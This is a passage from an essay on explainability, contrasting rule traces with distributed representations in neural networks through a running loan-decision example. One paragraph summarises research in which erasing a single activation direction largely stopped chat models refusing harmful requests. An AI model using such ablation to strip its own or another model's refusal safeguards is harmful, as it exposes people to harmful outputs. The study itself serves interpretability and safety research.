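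Importance ratings require only a list of named items, not rules, which matters for premise 4. The lender that adds up points could rate arrears 8 and a recent move 2, and a short program could use these ratings to choose which items from the printed calculation to mention.

### Recording the reasons, or building new ones

William Swartout tried to supply the missing justifications in a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in too large a dose. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows try an earlier version and ask him any questions aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could describe its methods in English, but it had no record of the medical reasons for them.

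Swartout (1983) compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the digitalis adviser. XPLAIN starts with facts about the field, for example that digitalis and high blood calcium both make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker. It also has general methods, such as how to anticipate sensitivity to a drug. XPLAIN breaks a broad goal into smaller and smaller steps until it has a working program, and records how it used the facts and methods at each step. It can then use this record to justify the adviser's behaviour, for instance by citing the effect on the heart as the reason to reduce the dose.

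XPLAIN comes much closer than MYCIN to what premise 4 requires. A lender's system could use a similar store of facts to record how job loss, moving and missed payments are linked. But XPLAIN has its causal knowledge only because someone entered it. The premise is therefore false as a general statement about symbolic systems, since MYCIN reached its conclusions by rules and often held no record of the causes behind them.

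Deciding whether to mention a step is a separate task from justifying it. According to Southwick, XPLAIN used a label on each step of a method to show which kinds of user should see it. The program then left out steps irrelevant to the user, such as those included only because the computer needed them. As with importance ratings, the builder had to judge in advance what each kind of user would want.

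Michael Wick and William Thompson instead built explanations separately from the trace. Such an explanation can leave out the program's bookkeeping and follow an order that makes sense to a reader, but it may no longer be faithful to how the program decided. If the lender refused an applicant under the arrears rule, a separate program might give a good argument based on his low income instead. Separating the explanation from the trace also removes much of the advantage of having rules, because a program that doesn't use the trace could just as well explain a neural network's decision.

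### Ten rules for one sum

The adding lender shows how much selection the rule format itself provides. Its threshold of three adverse facts corresponds to ten rules with three conditions each, one for every possible set of three facts:

$$\binom{5}{3} = \frac{5 \times 4 \times 3}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 10.$$

MYCIN's builders would have divided the policy in much the same way, since Davis and colleagues report that they put alternative sets of conditions into separate rules.

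Suppose an applicant has been in the same job for years, but all four other facts count against him. Four of the ten rules match:

- arrears, low income and high debt;
- arrears, low income and a recent move;
- arrears, high debt and a recent move;
- low income, high debt and a recent move.

If the program stops at the first match, it will cite three facts and omit the fourth. The order of the rules determines which fact it omits, but doesn't affect whom the lender accepts. If the ten rules were in random order, there would be a one in four chance that the explanation left out the arrears. Two lenders with identical policies could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, and both would be correct, because any three adverse facts are enough for a refusal.

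The policy also doesn't specify which order is right. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of the four facts has a responsibility of one half, because one other fact would have to change before the refusal depended on it. The rule trace hides this tie by displaying whichever rule came first. Other symbolic models have similar problems. A decision tree, for example, can print tests that made no difference to the outcome.

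If the program tries every rule, as MYCIN did, the order no longer matters, but the program doesn't select anything either. It prints four rules, which together mention each of the four facts three times. The applicant learns no more from these than from the original sum. With larger policies, the trace soon becomes unmanageable. A lender that refused anyone with at least ten of twenty adverse facts would need 184,756 rules of this form, and an applicant with fifteen of them would match 3,003 rules.

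The lender could choose the order deliberately. Six of the ten rules mention arrears, and if these came first, every refused applicant in arrears would be told about the arrears. This may well be a sensible way to select causes, but as with the original three rules, whoever orders the rules selects the causes, and does so once for all applicants and all questions.

The adding system can do the same thing without any rules. It could go through the facts in a fixed order, starting with arrears, stop as soon as the score reached 3, and give the facts counted so far as its explanation. For the applicant with four adverse facts, that explanation would be arrears, low income and high debt, the same as the ten rules would give if the lender arranged them in the corresponding order. The system can stop early because no fact has a negative weight, so later facts can't bring the score back below 3.

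In this example, the symbolic system has no advantage in selecting facts. Each system can produce the same three facts, and each needs someone to decide which come first. The symbolic systems in this section do have an advantage in providing candidates to select from, because a person who writes a rule has to divide the decision into conditions and give each a meaning. Clancey could label conditions as context, and Wallis and Shortliffe could rate concepts for importance, because the conditions and concepts already existed as separate items.

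The adding lender shares this advantage only because its five inputs have names and go straight into the total. If it had the layer of four hidden units described earlier, the steps between its named inputs and the decision would have no names. If an applicant could type HOW, as MYCIN's users did, the program would have to answer with a hidden unit's activation, and nobody would have written a template to put that into English.

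## Why a network may hold no separate reasons to choose among

The lender could answer HOW questions much as MYCIN did if somebody worked out what each hidden unit responds to and wrote the missing English template for it, but this works only if each unit stands for one thing. By 1989 AI researchers had already suggested that a unit might not stand for one thing, because a network holds its knowledge in numerical weights spread over the whole system, with no explicit statement of it anywhere. One proposed remedy was to build networks with more structure, so that every intermediate state would have a meaning that an explanation could use. Most networks today instead get their internal structure from training, which does not assign a fixed job to any unit.

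### Three facts in two units

Suppose the lender's network has to pass three facts about an applicant (arrears, low income and a recent move) through a layer of only two hidden units, whose activations can be negative. It can represent each fact as a pattern across both units: 1 and 1 for arrears, −2 and 1 for low income, and 1 and −2 for a recent move. If several facts are true, the network adds their patterns together.

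| Facts true of the applicant | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Arrears | 1 | 1 |
| Low income | −2 | 1 |
| Recent move | 1 | −2 |
| Arrears and low income | −1 | 2 |
| Arrears and recent move | 2 | −1 |
| Low income and recent move | −1 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Units in the next layer can recover the facts with three tests. The applicant is in arrears if the two activations add up to at least 1, has a low income if unit 1 is at −1 or below, and has recently moved if unit 2 is at −1 or below. These tests give the right answer for seven of the eight rows. They fail when all three facts are true, because the patterns cancel out and leave both units at zero, as they are when none of the facts is true. If such applicants are rare, the network can use two units instead of three and make few mistakes.

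This is a *distributed representation*, in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many items. A *feature* is a property that a network represents internally, whether by one unit or by a pattern over many. Features are in *superposition* when a layer represents more of them than it has units by letting their patterns overlap.

Unit 1 is positive both for applicants who are in arrears and for applicants who have recently moved. The two facts have little to do with each other, so no sensible label fits the unit. Switching it off doesn't isolate a fact either. For an applicant whose only adverse fact is low income, the layer produces −2 and 1. Setting unit 1 to 0 changes these values to 0 and 1, and the next layer then wrongly registers that the applicant is in arrears.

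Subtracting the whole arrears pattern works much better. For an applicant in arrears who has recently moved, it turns 2 and −1 into 1 and −2, which is the pattern for a recent move. So the layer does hold three separate facts, but somebody has to know the patterns to find them. The patterns are known here because they were chosen for the example, but nobody chose them in a trained network, and there may be no such patterns.

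### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

The best-known argument that some networks contain nothing separate to find is about human beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content. A belief can help to cause one thought or action and play no part in another.
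2. In some networks, no separate state or part stands for any one proposition.
3. In such a network, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition helped to cause an answer.
4. So if human memory works like such a network, people do not have beliefs as common sense understands them.

They defended only this conditional conclusion and did not argue that human memory really works this way.

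To illustrate premise 1, they describe a woman called Alice who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks will be there. Either desire would have been enough to make her go. According to common sense, her wish to see the assistant could still be the only one that caused the trip. In the same way, when the rule-based lender refused the applicant with all five adverse facts, rule 1 caused the refusal and rule 2 played no part.

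To support premise 2, they trained a network, Network A, to classify sixteen short propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". They coded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the property. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

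The same four hidden units handled all sixteen propositions, so each weight helped to code many of them. Many of the weights and hidden units took part each time the network judged a proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role.

The network also gave correct answers about propositions it had never met. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. The training list included statements that could support the first answer, namely that dogs have legs and that both cats and dogs have fur, paws and fleas. A rule-based program that reached the same answer could print the statements it had used. Network A keeps no such record, and if premise 3 is right, there is no fact about which statements its answer was based on.

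Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". In a symbolic model, one could point to the added line, but the differences between the two networks were many and widespread, and did not correspond systematically to separate propositions. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, if the two networks started from different random weights, as is usual, their final weights would probably have differed widely even with identical training lists. A more direct test would have been to erase one proposition from a network and check whether it still judged the other fifteen correctly, but Ramsey and colleagues report no such attempt.

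The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to using such networks as evidence about people: they are too simple to explain even short-term memory. This matters for step 4, but only steps 2 and 3 apply to the lender, because an explanation of a loan refusal doesn't depend on how human memory works. Suppose the lender's network has learned from past loans that borrowers in arrears often default, and that borrowers with low income and high debt do too. If step 3 is right, no one could truthfully say that the network refused an applicant because of the first lesson and not the second.

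The argument is about stored knowledge, however, and the facts about the applicant are still separate from each other. Even if the network's knowledge were completely mixed, the lender could change the arrears entry in the application, run the network again and see whether the decision changed. The argument therefore does not rule out an explanation that names only inputs, though it may rule out an explanation of how the network got from those inputs to the decision.

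### Causes without a place of their own

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that a network might store propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor, for example, can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses. The sentence would be hard to spot in memory, but someone who understood the system could delete it without changing the rest of the text. They conceded that they could not rule out a similar hidden code in a network, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

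When Network A judges "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Other critics proposed that this pattern is the network's representation of the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a network has only one activation pattern at a time, whereas people hold beliefs for years without thinking about them. For example, you have probably believed for a long time that kangaroos are marsupials, even if you last thought about it years ago.

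That is a good reason not to identify beliefs with activation patterns, but it matters much less for explaining decisions. An explanation of a refusal has to identify what was active while the network processed that application, and brief patterns suit this purpose well. In the two-unit example, the pattern for arrears is present only when the applicant is in arrears.

Critics then proposed that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so no one can say that one disposition was at work on a particular occasion and another was not. Two later papers dispute this step, which is central to their argument.

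Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but denies that this stops a representation from being a cause. She compares such a representation to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Molecular genetics treats the gene as a distinct item with a distinct effect on the body. Its chemical structure is complicated and may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry, yet nobody concludes that the gene doesn't cause the disease. In the same way, a belief could be a single item in one description of a system and a scattered collection of weights in another. This resembles Smolensky's view that a network can look much more like a symbolic model when described at a higher level.

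Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a concrete counterexample to the original argument. They took the argument to assume that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded by the same units and connections must be active too. Egan describes their model as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The reply to this counterexample is that no part of the model is both really distributed and really able to act separately.

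The assumption fails for activation patterns, at least, because facts can share units without all being active at once. In the two-unit layer, all three facts use both units, but when a recent house move is the only one that applies to an applicant, the patterns for arrears and low income are absent. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* calls weights a network's only form of memory. It is harder to say whether weights can be separated in the same way, because all of them are present for every decision.

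Even if Egan is right that separate causes exist at some level of description, they may be very hard to find. She concedes that it may not be obvious how to add or remove one proposition in a distributed network, whereas in a symbolic model one adds or deletes the corresponding data structure. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a mathematical result that leaves a similar gap. Hannes Leitgeb proved that systems with distributed representations can represent and solve substantially the same things as a certain class of symbolic systems, which can withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. But the proof shows only that a symbolic counterpart exists and gives no method for finding it.

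This is a problem for premise 4 if the premise means that networks *cannot* contain the structure needed for selection. But it doesn't weaken Bennetot and colleagues' conclusion, because a lender that has to search for the patterns behind its decisions has more work to do than one that can read a rule trace.

### Whether hidden units mean anything

Some authors still hold that the search for separate reasons in a network is hopeless. The computer scientist Walid Saba makes this case in a blog post on explainable AI for Communications of the ACM, based on Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 criticism of neural networks. He argues that explaining a decision means running the inference backwards, from the result to the parts that produced it. A symbolic system makes this possible because it keeps a structure that shows how it assembled the parts. A network, he argues, loses the parts once it has added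 them up.

His example is a hidden unit with two inputs and an activation of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give 0.87, so no one can tell from the number alone which combination produced it. From this he concludes that neither a single unit nor any collection of units can have a meaning, and that no explanation of a network is possible.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that somebody has kept only the sum. The lender that adds up points can reach a score of 3 in ten ways, and the score alone doesn't show which one it used, but the printed calculation does. A network's operator has all the weights and can record every activation, and the two together show exactly what each input added to the 0.87. Symbolic programs need a record too, because nobody can tell from the number 21 that a program calculated it as 3 × (5 + 2) unless the program has stored the expression.

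More seriously, Saba argues that the items in a network's record may have no meaning people can understand. In a later post, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, he writes that networks break their inputs into semantically meaningless "microfeatures", so nobody can explain the output in terms of the original parts. In the two-unit example, this is true of unit 1 alone. But in his earlier post he also allows that a collection of hidden units usually represents some noticeable feature, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, an explanation could name those features, provided researchers can find the collections and show that they affect the output.

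### Changing one thing inside a network

Experiments on trained networks can test this. Experimenters look for a *direction*, a fixed proportion in which many activations rise and fall together, such as the equal rise in both units that signals arrears in the example. They then strengthen or erase the direction while the network runs. If only one behaviour changes, the direction is a fairly separate cause of that behaviour.

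Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (weights and similar trained numbers). For each model, they derived a direction from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was erased, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Performance on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests changed little, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

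Ramsey and colleagues asked their critics for this kind of evidence. The representation is spread across many units that also have other functions, yet the experimenters could remove it without wrecking those functions. The result does not show that every reason a network acts on is as easy to separate. Refusing is a broad behaviour that developers deliberately train into chat models, and a direction for refusing is more like the lender's final decision than a reason for it, such as the arrears. To explain why a model refused a particular request, researchers would still need to know what in the request activated the direction.

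Erasing one feature's direction can also affect other features that overlap with it. In the two-unit layer, an applicant with low income and a recent move produces activations of −1 and −1. This pattern lies on the same line as the arrears direction but points the opposite way, so erasing that direction reduces both activations to 0. The layer then holds no information about either adverse fact, although the applicant was never in arrears and the experimenter meant to remove only information about arrears. A test on applicants with one adverse fact each would not have revealed this.

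In later work on refusal, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different search method and found several directions that control refusal independently. They also found that changing one direction can alter the effect of another even when the two are at right angles, so that neither contains any part of the other. This can happen because later layers do not simply add up what they receive. Naming the first refusal direction as *the* internal cause would therefore have been premature.

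### When a backup takes over

These experiments rest on the idea that a cause is something whose removal changes the result. The philosopher Andy Clark had used the same idea to answer Ramsey and colleagues. As Stich summarises the proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. So only the first belief caused the call, and we can conclude this without locating either belief in the brain or the network.

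Stich objected with a story about Inspector Clouseau. A butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. Suppose only his belief about the train led him to this conclusion. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the belief about the train was not a cause of his conclusion, although it was the only belief that led him to it.

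The test also fails for the rule-based lender, because rule 2 would have refused the original applicant anyway. But investigators can read that lender's rule trace instead. With a network, they often depend on removal tests to find out what caused the decision, so backups are a much bigger problem.

A backup unit in a network can mislead an experimenter. Suppose a hidden unit, P, has an activation of 1 whenever a loan applicant is in arrears. The backup unit, Q, receives 1 from the arrears input and −1 from P, so its activation is normally 0. The lender refuses if P and Q add up to at least 1. For an applicant in arrears, P is 1, Q is 0 and the lender refuses. If the experimenter switches P off, Q no longer receives the −1, so it rises to 1 and the lender still refuses. The experimenter might conclude that P made no difference, although P alone produced the original refusal.

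In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backups of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and traced the answer, "Mary", largely to three *attention heads*, components that copy information from one part of a text to another. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

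Backups also occur at a larger scale. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled whole attention layers of a language model and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. The effect appeared even in models trained without *dropout*, a method that randomly switches units off during training and so favours networks with spares. Backups can therefore develop without a training procedure that deliberately disables parts of the network.

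An experimenter can partly avoid this problem by holding other parts at their values from the original run. If the experimenter switches P off while holding Q at 0, the sum drops to 0 and the refusal disappears, which correctly identifies P as the unit that caused the refusal. Nobody can freeze Clouseau's memory of the hotel in this way, so networks are easier to investigate than people in this respect. But the experimenter has to decide which parts to hold fixed, and that choice determines which question the experiment answers. Holding Q fixed shows that P produced this refusal, while letting Q respond shows that the lender would have refused even if P had failed. An applicant who asks what caused the decision probably wants the first answer, but an engineer deciding whether repairing P is enough needs the second.

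## Genuine and spurious correlations as a reason for the difference

Bennetot and colleagues gave spurious correlation as their reason. They did not appeal to overlapping features or backup units, which make it hard to find separate causes inside a network. Premise 2 is that naming the main causes of a decision requires telling genuine correlations from spurious ones, and premise 3 is that telling them apart requires further variables and equations. They took premise 3 from Simon's 1954 paper on inferring causes from data.

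### Simon's problem with three variables

Suppose a lender's records contain three quantities for each past borrower: how often the borrower moved house (x), how many payments the borrower missed (y) and how many weeks the borrower spent out of work (z). Moves and missed payments correlate at 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The lender suspects that this correlation is spurious, because unemployment may lead people both to move and to miss payments. Weeks out of work correlate at 0.8 with moves and at 0.5 with missed payments. The *partial correlation* of x and y given z measures how closely moves and missed payments still go together after allowing for unemployment:

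$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.75}} = 0.$$

So once the lender allows for time out of work, borrowers who moved more often show no linear tendency to miss more payments. This result fits the suspicion, but it fits another account equally well. Perhaps people lose their jobs because they move away, and being out of work then makes them miss payments. In that case, moving is a genuine but indirect cause of missed payments.

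The table compares the two accounts. Each variable is measured in standard deviations from its average. u and v are other influences, each uncorrelated with the other and with the cause in its own equation.

| | Common cause | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Account | unemployment causes moves and missed payments | moves cause unemployment, which causes missed payments |
| Equations | x = 0.8z + u, y = 0.5z + v | z = 0.8x + u, y = 0.5z + v |
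| Correlation of x and y | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Partial correlation given z | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on y of raising x by 1 | none | 0.4 |

The accounts differ only in what they imply would happen if somebody intervened, for example by helping borrowers to stay where they are, and we cannot tell from the three correlations which account is right about that.

Fennell (2005), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics*, explains how Simon chose between such accounts. Simon assumed that the researcher knows the order of the variables in time, and that no omitted factor affects two of them. Each variable can then depend only on earlier ones, and the researcher can calculate the strength of every link from the correlations. If borrowers lost their jobs, then moved, then missed payments, the calculated effect of moving on missed payments is zero, so the correlation between the two is spurious.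 If they moved before they lost their jobs, the same correlations imply that moving led to missed payments by causing unemployment.

Simon claimed that under these assumptions correlation does prove causation. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that equations alone do not determine which variables are causes and which are effects. Fennell adds that however many variables a researcher includes, the remaining links could still be spurious. The closure of a local factory, for instance, might affect all three of the lender's variables. Fennell proposes reading each equation as a description of a mechanism, but concedes that this requires so much background knowledge that it almost assumes the problem is already solved.

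Premise 3 is therefore true but understated. The lender needs the extra variable and the equations, but also some knowledge of causal order that the data do not contain. Neither written rules nor a network's weights supply this knowledge by themselves.

### Causes in the world and causes of the output

Simon's problem concerns what makes borrowers miss payments. A refused applicant may want to know something else, namely what made the system refuse.

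*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates these questions by giving every fact two variables, the true feature of the person and the input entered into the system. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can change the input without changing the person. Entering "no" under "moved in the past year" doesn't give anyone back a job, and it leaves the other four entries as they were. The confounding that troubled Simon therefore doesn't arise, and the only causal knowledge needed to work out an input's effect on the output is that the inputs cause the output.

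They give the example of a system with two yes-or-no inputs that always agree in the data. The system copies the first input to its output and ignores the second, but an observer would find that both correlate perfectly with the output. Someone who can run the system could change only the second input, see that the output stays the same, and conclude that this input is irrelevant. Some methods of scoring inputs still assign it importance.

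*Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant to an outcome if setting the feature to different values changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes. This definition covers both questions. Suppose that unemployment causes both moving and missed payments, as in the first account. A recent move is then irrelevant to whether a borrower misses payments. But if the adding lender refuses an applicant with exactly three adverse facts, including a recent move, the move is relevant to the refusal, because without it the score would be 2.

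Bennetot and colleagues give a similar example. Suppose that in the photographs used to train a captioning system, older people appear with park benches more often than young adults do. The system may then write "senior" whenever it detects a bench, whatever the person's age. The correlation between benches and age is spurious, since sitting on a bench does not affect how old someone is, but the bench is a real cause of the caption. If someone painted the bench out of the picture, the caption would change.

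A good selective explanation of that caption would name the bench. A program that first discarded all spurious correlations, as premise 2 seems to require, would hide the fault that a developer needs to find. This is a particular problem for Bennetot and colleagues, who want explanations to expose bias so that developers can correct it. Premise 2 is therefore false when the question is what caused the output.

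Being able to change the inputs doesn't make the search for causes easy. The lender with five yes-or-no facts could run all 32 possible applications through its network, but nobody can try every possible change to a photograph. A developer has to think of the bench as a possible cause before testing it, and then remove it without leaving a patch that itself affects the caption. An applicant, who cannot run the lender's system, has to rely on someone who can. Simon's paper does not address these difficulties of search and access.

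### Rules can contain the same correlations

An algorithm that learns its rules from data can pick up the same correlations as a network. Caruana (2017) described an example in a talk about medical AI. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of system to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One that learned rules produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk.

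The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment brought their risk of death below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home patients with asthma who needed hospital treatment to survive.

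Caruana thinks a neural network trained on the same problem had probably learned the pattern too. The researchers decided against using the network on patients because they had discovered the asthma problem only by reading the rules and could not tell what other bad patterns the network contained. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later, more readable model showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule learner had missed. The researchers believe the network had learned those as well.

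This is good evidence that rules make a dubious correlation easier to notice, but not that they avoid one. The example also shows that sorting correlations into genuine and spurious is the wrong way to identify dangerous rules. If Caruana's account is right, asthma led to prompt treatment, which led to survival, so the correlation was genuine by Simon's standard. The rule was dangerous because acting on it would have removed the prompt treatment.

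Machine learning researchers often use "spurious" more loosely than Simon did. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) initially reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, holds for new data, resembles what a person would use, or causes harm. The asthma rule is spurious by the last criterion. Conversely, a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well without affecting them.

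People who write rules by hand can avoid spurious correlations, but only as far as they judge the causes correctly. Whoever wrote MYCIN's tetracycline rule knew that the drug harms growing teeth. A loan officer might leave recent moves out of her rules because she thinks moving is a by-product of losing a job. Another might include them because several movers defaulted on him last year. In each case, a person has done the causal reasoning before the system exists.

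A lender could apply the same judgement to a network by deleting the input for recent moves, but the developer of the captioning system could not remove benches this way, because photographs have no separate input for them.

### When people want reasons that hold in the world

Bennetot and colleagues could reply that many people who ask about a decision want reasons that are true of the world, not just of the model. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient is at low risk because of asthma wants to know whether asthma protects people. Premise 2 is much more plausible for such questions, because citing a correlation that is spurious in the world would answer them falsely.

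People may also mistake an explanation of an AI system's output for an explanation of the world, as Tešić and Hahn (2022) found in two experiments reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, on how to get a higher salary. For each of nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with that factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom.

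One group saw no AI system. Another learned that a system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also read an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. People who read the explanations recommended the factors more strongly than the other groups did, but they did not rate them as significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did. So the explanations seem to have changed what participants thought would raise Tom's salary, without changing how well they thought the factors predicted it. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for an advanced degree or the employment sector, which people already recommended highly.

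In the second experiment, with 271 people, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations and not what causes higher salaries. The note lowered their recommendations to about the level of people who had seen no explanations. A lender that attributes a refusal to a recent move could add a similar note, so that the applicant understands that not moving might have got her the loan but would not necessarily have made her more likely to repay it.

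Researchers have also tried to make networks select real-world causes. In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) study systems in which one network selects words from a text and another predicts from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation in one respect, because the words left out cannot have influenced the prediction, but they can still point to the wrong cause. In beer reviews, for example, beers from a good brand tend to both taste and smell good, so a system that predicts smell ratings may select comments about taste.

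Liu and colleagues calculate how accurately a system could predict a beer's smell rating from comments about its taste alone. They assume that half of all beers come from good brands. A review praises the taste with a probability of 0.9 if the brand is good and 0.1 if it is not, and the same probabilities apply to the smell. The smell rating agrees with the smell comment 90% of the time. If the taste comment is positive, the smell comment is also positive with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of a positive smell rating is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. A system could therefore ignore the comments about smell and still predict the rating correctly about three quarters of the time.

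Their solution resembles Simon's test. They train the system to choose words so that the rest of the review adds no information about the rating. Given the comment about smell, the comment about taste doesn't help predict the rating, just as moves didn't help predict missed payments once the lender allowed for unemployment. On standard datasets, this improved agreement with the words people had marked as relevant, with one measure up to 13.7% higher than for earlier methods.

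The method counts against premise 4's claim that networks lack this kind of structure. But it depends on knowing the causal order, which is easy here because annotators read the comments before they assign the ratings. It also guarantees only that the selection includes all the direct causes, so a separate penalty on length has to keep the selection short.

### Whether explanations reveal spurious signs

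In the bench example, the developer already suspects the bench. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who have no such suspicion. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class, they planted a spurious signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

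To check whether a network relied on the sign, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as defective if this moved more than 85% of the images into the class with the planted sign, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. This check only requires changing the inputs, so anyone who already suspects that a network relies on the hospital tag can measure the tag's effect without an explanation method.

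Adebayo and colleagues then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the important parts of an image, scores for how much the output depends on a concept the user chose, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They scored the heat maps by their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the planted sign. On this scale, unrelated images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is high. With the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for defective networks, but also between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal networks, which ignored the tag. With dog photographs, the simplest method scored higher for normal networks (0.76) than for defective ones (0.71). All four methods did poorly on the blur.

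Adebayo and colleagues' numerical evidence about *unknown* signs is harder to interpret. They compared heat maps from defective and normal networks on images without the sign. For three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps differed. They still conclude that the methods would not alert a user, which seems reasonable because someone checking a single network has no normal one to compare it with.

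They also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signs. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
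| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people given both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the defective network. Differences of one point call for caution, since warned participants who saw no explanation gave the defective network a higher median than the normal one. The user must also choose which concept to score, so concept scores would reveal the bench only to someone who thought to test for benches.

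Heat maps sometimes reveal a sign that nobody expected. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues in which heat maps showed that a pneumonia detector relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient when they take the X-ray. But a token in the corner of the image is about as visible as such a sign can be, and a blur would have been much harder to spot.

Later researchers have challenged or tried to improve on these results. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signs after all, and proposes a score for comparing methods of every type. *Hide and Seek* (2026) presents a method that scores concepts in images and tests it on networks trained with a planted shortcut at four rates. As the networks came to rely on the shortcut, their accuracy on clean images fell, and so did the method's scores for real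 concepts (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on the two datasets). Three variants of a rival method did not reliably track the fall in accuracy. The test shows that the scores reflect how much a network relies on real concepts, but not that a user could identify the shortcut.

A correlation in the training data also doesn't prove that a network uses it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports on classifiers trained on sounds with a misleading background, such as birdsong with wind. For four of the five pairs of sounds, the classifier did better when the background was present, but for dogs barking near a clock, removing the clock made no significant difference. Someone who checked only the training data would therefore have wrongly suspected that the classifier relied on the clock.

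A more direct approach is to list suspected cues and test each one. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It first takes examples that contain a suspected cue but not the correct label that usually goes with it, and checks whether the classifier still chooses that label disproportionately often. A lender could similarly check whether its network would have refused recent movers who went on to repay. This comparison alone has Simon's problem, because those movers may also have had low incomes, and the network might have responded to that. *UNMASK* therefore tests the remaining cues on altered texts. The lender could do the equivalent by changing the entry for a recent move and running the application again.

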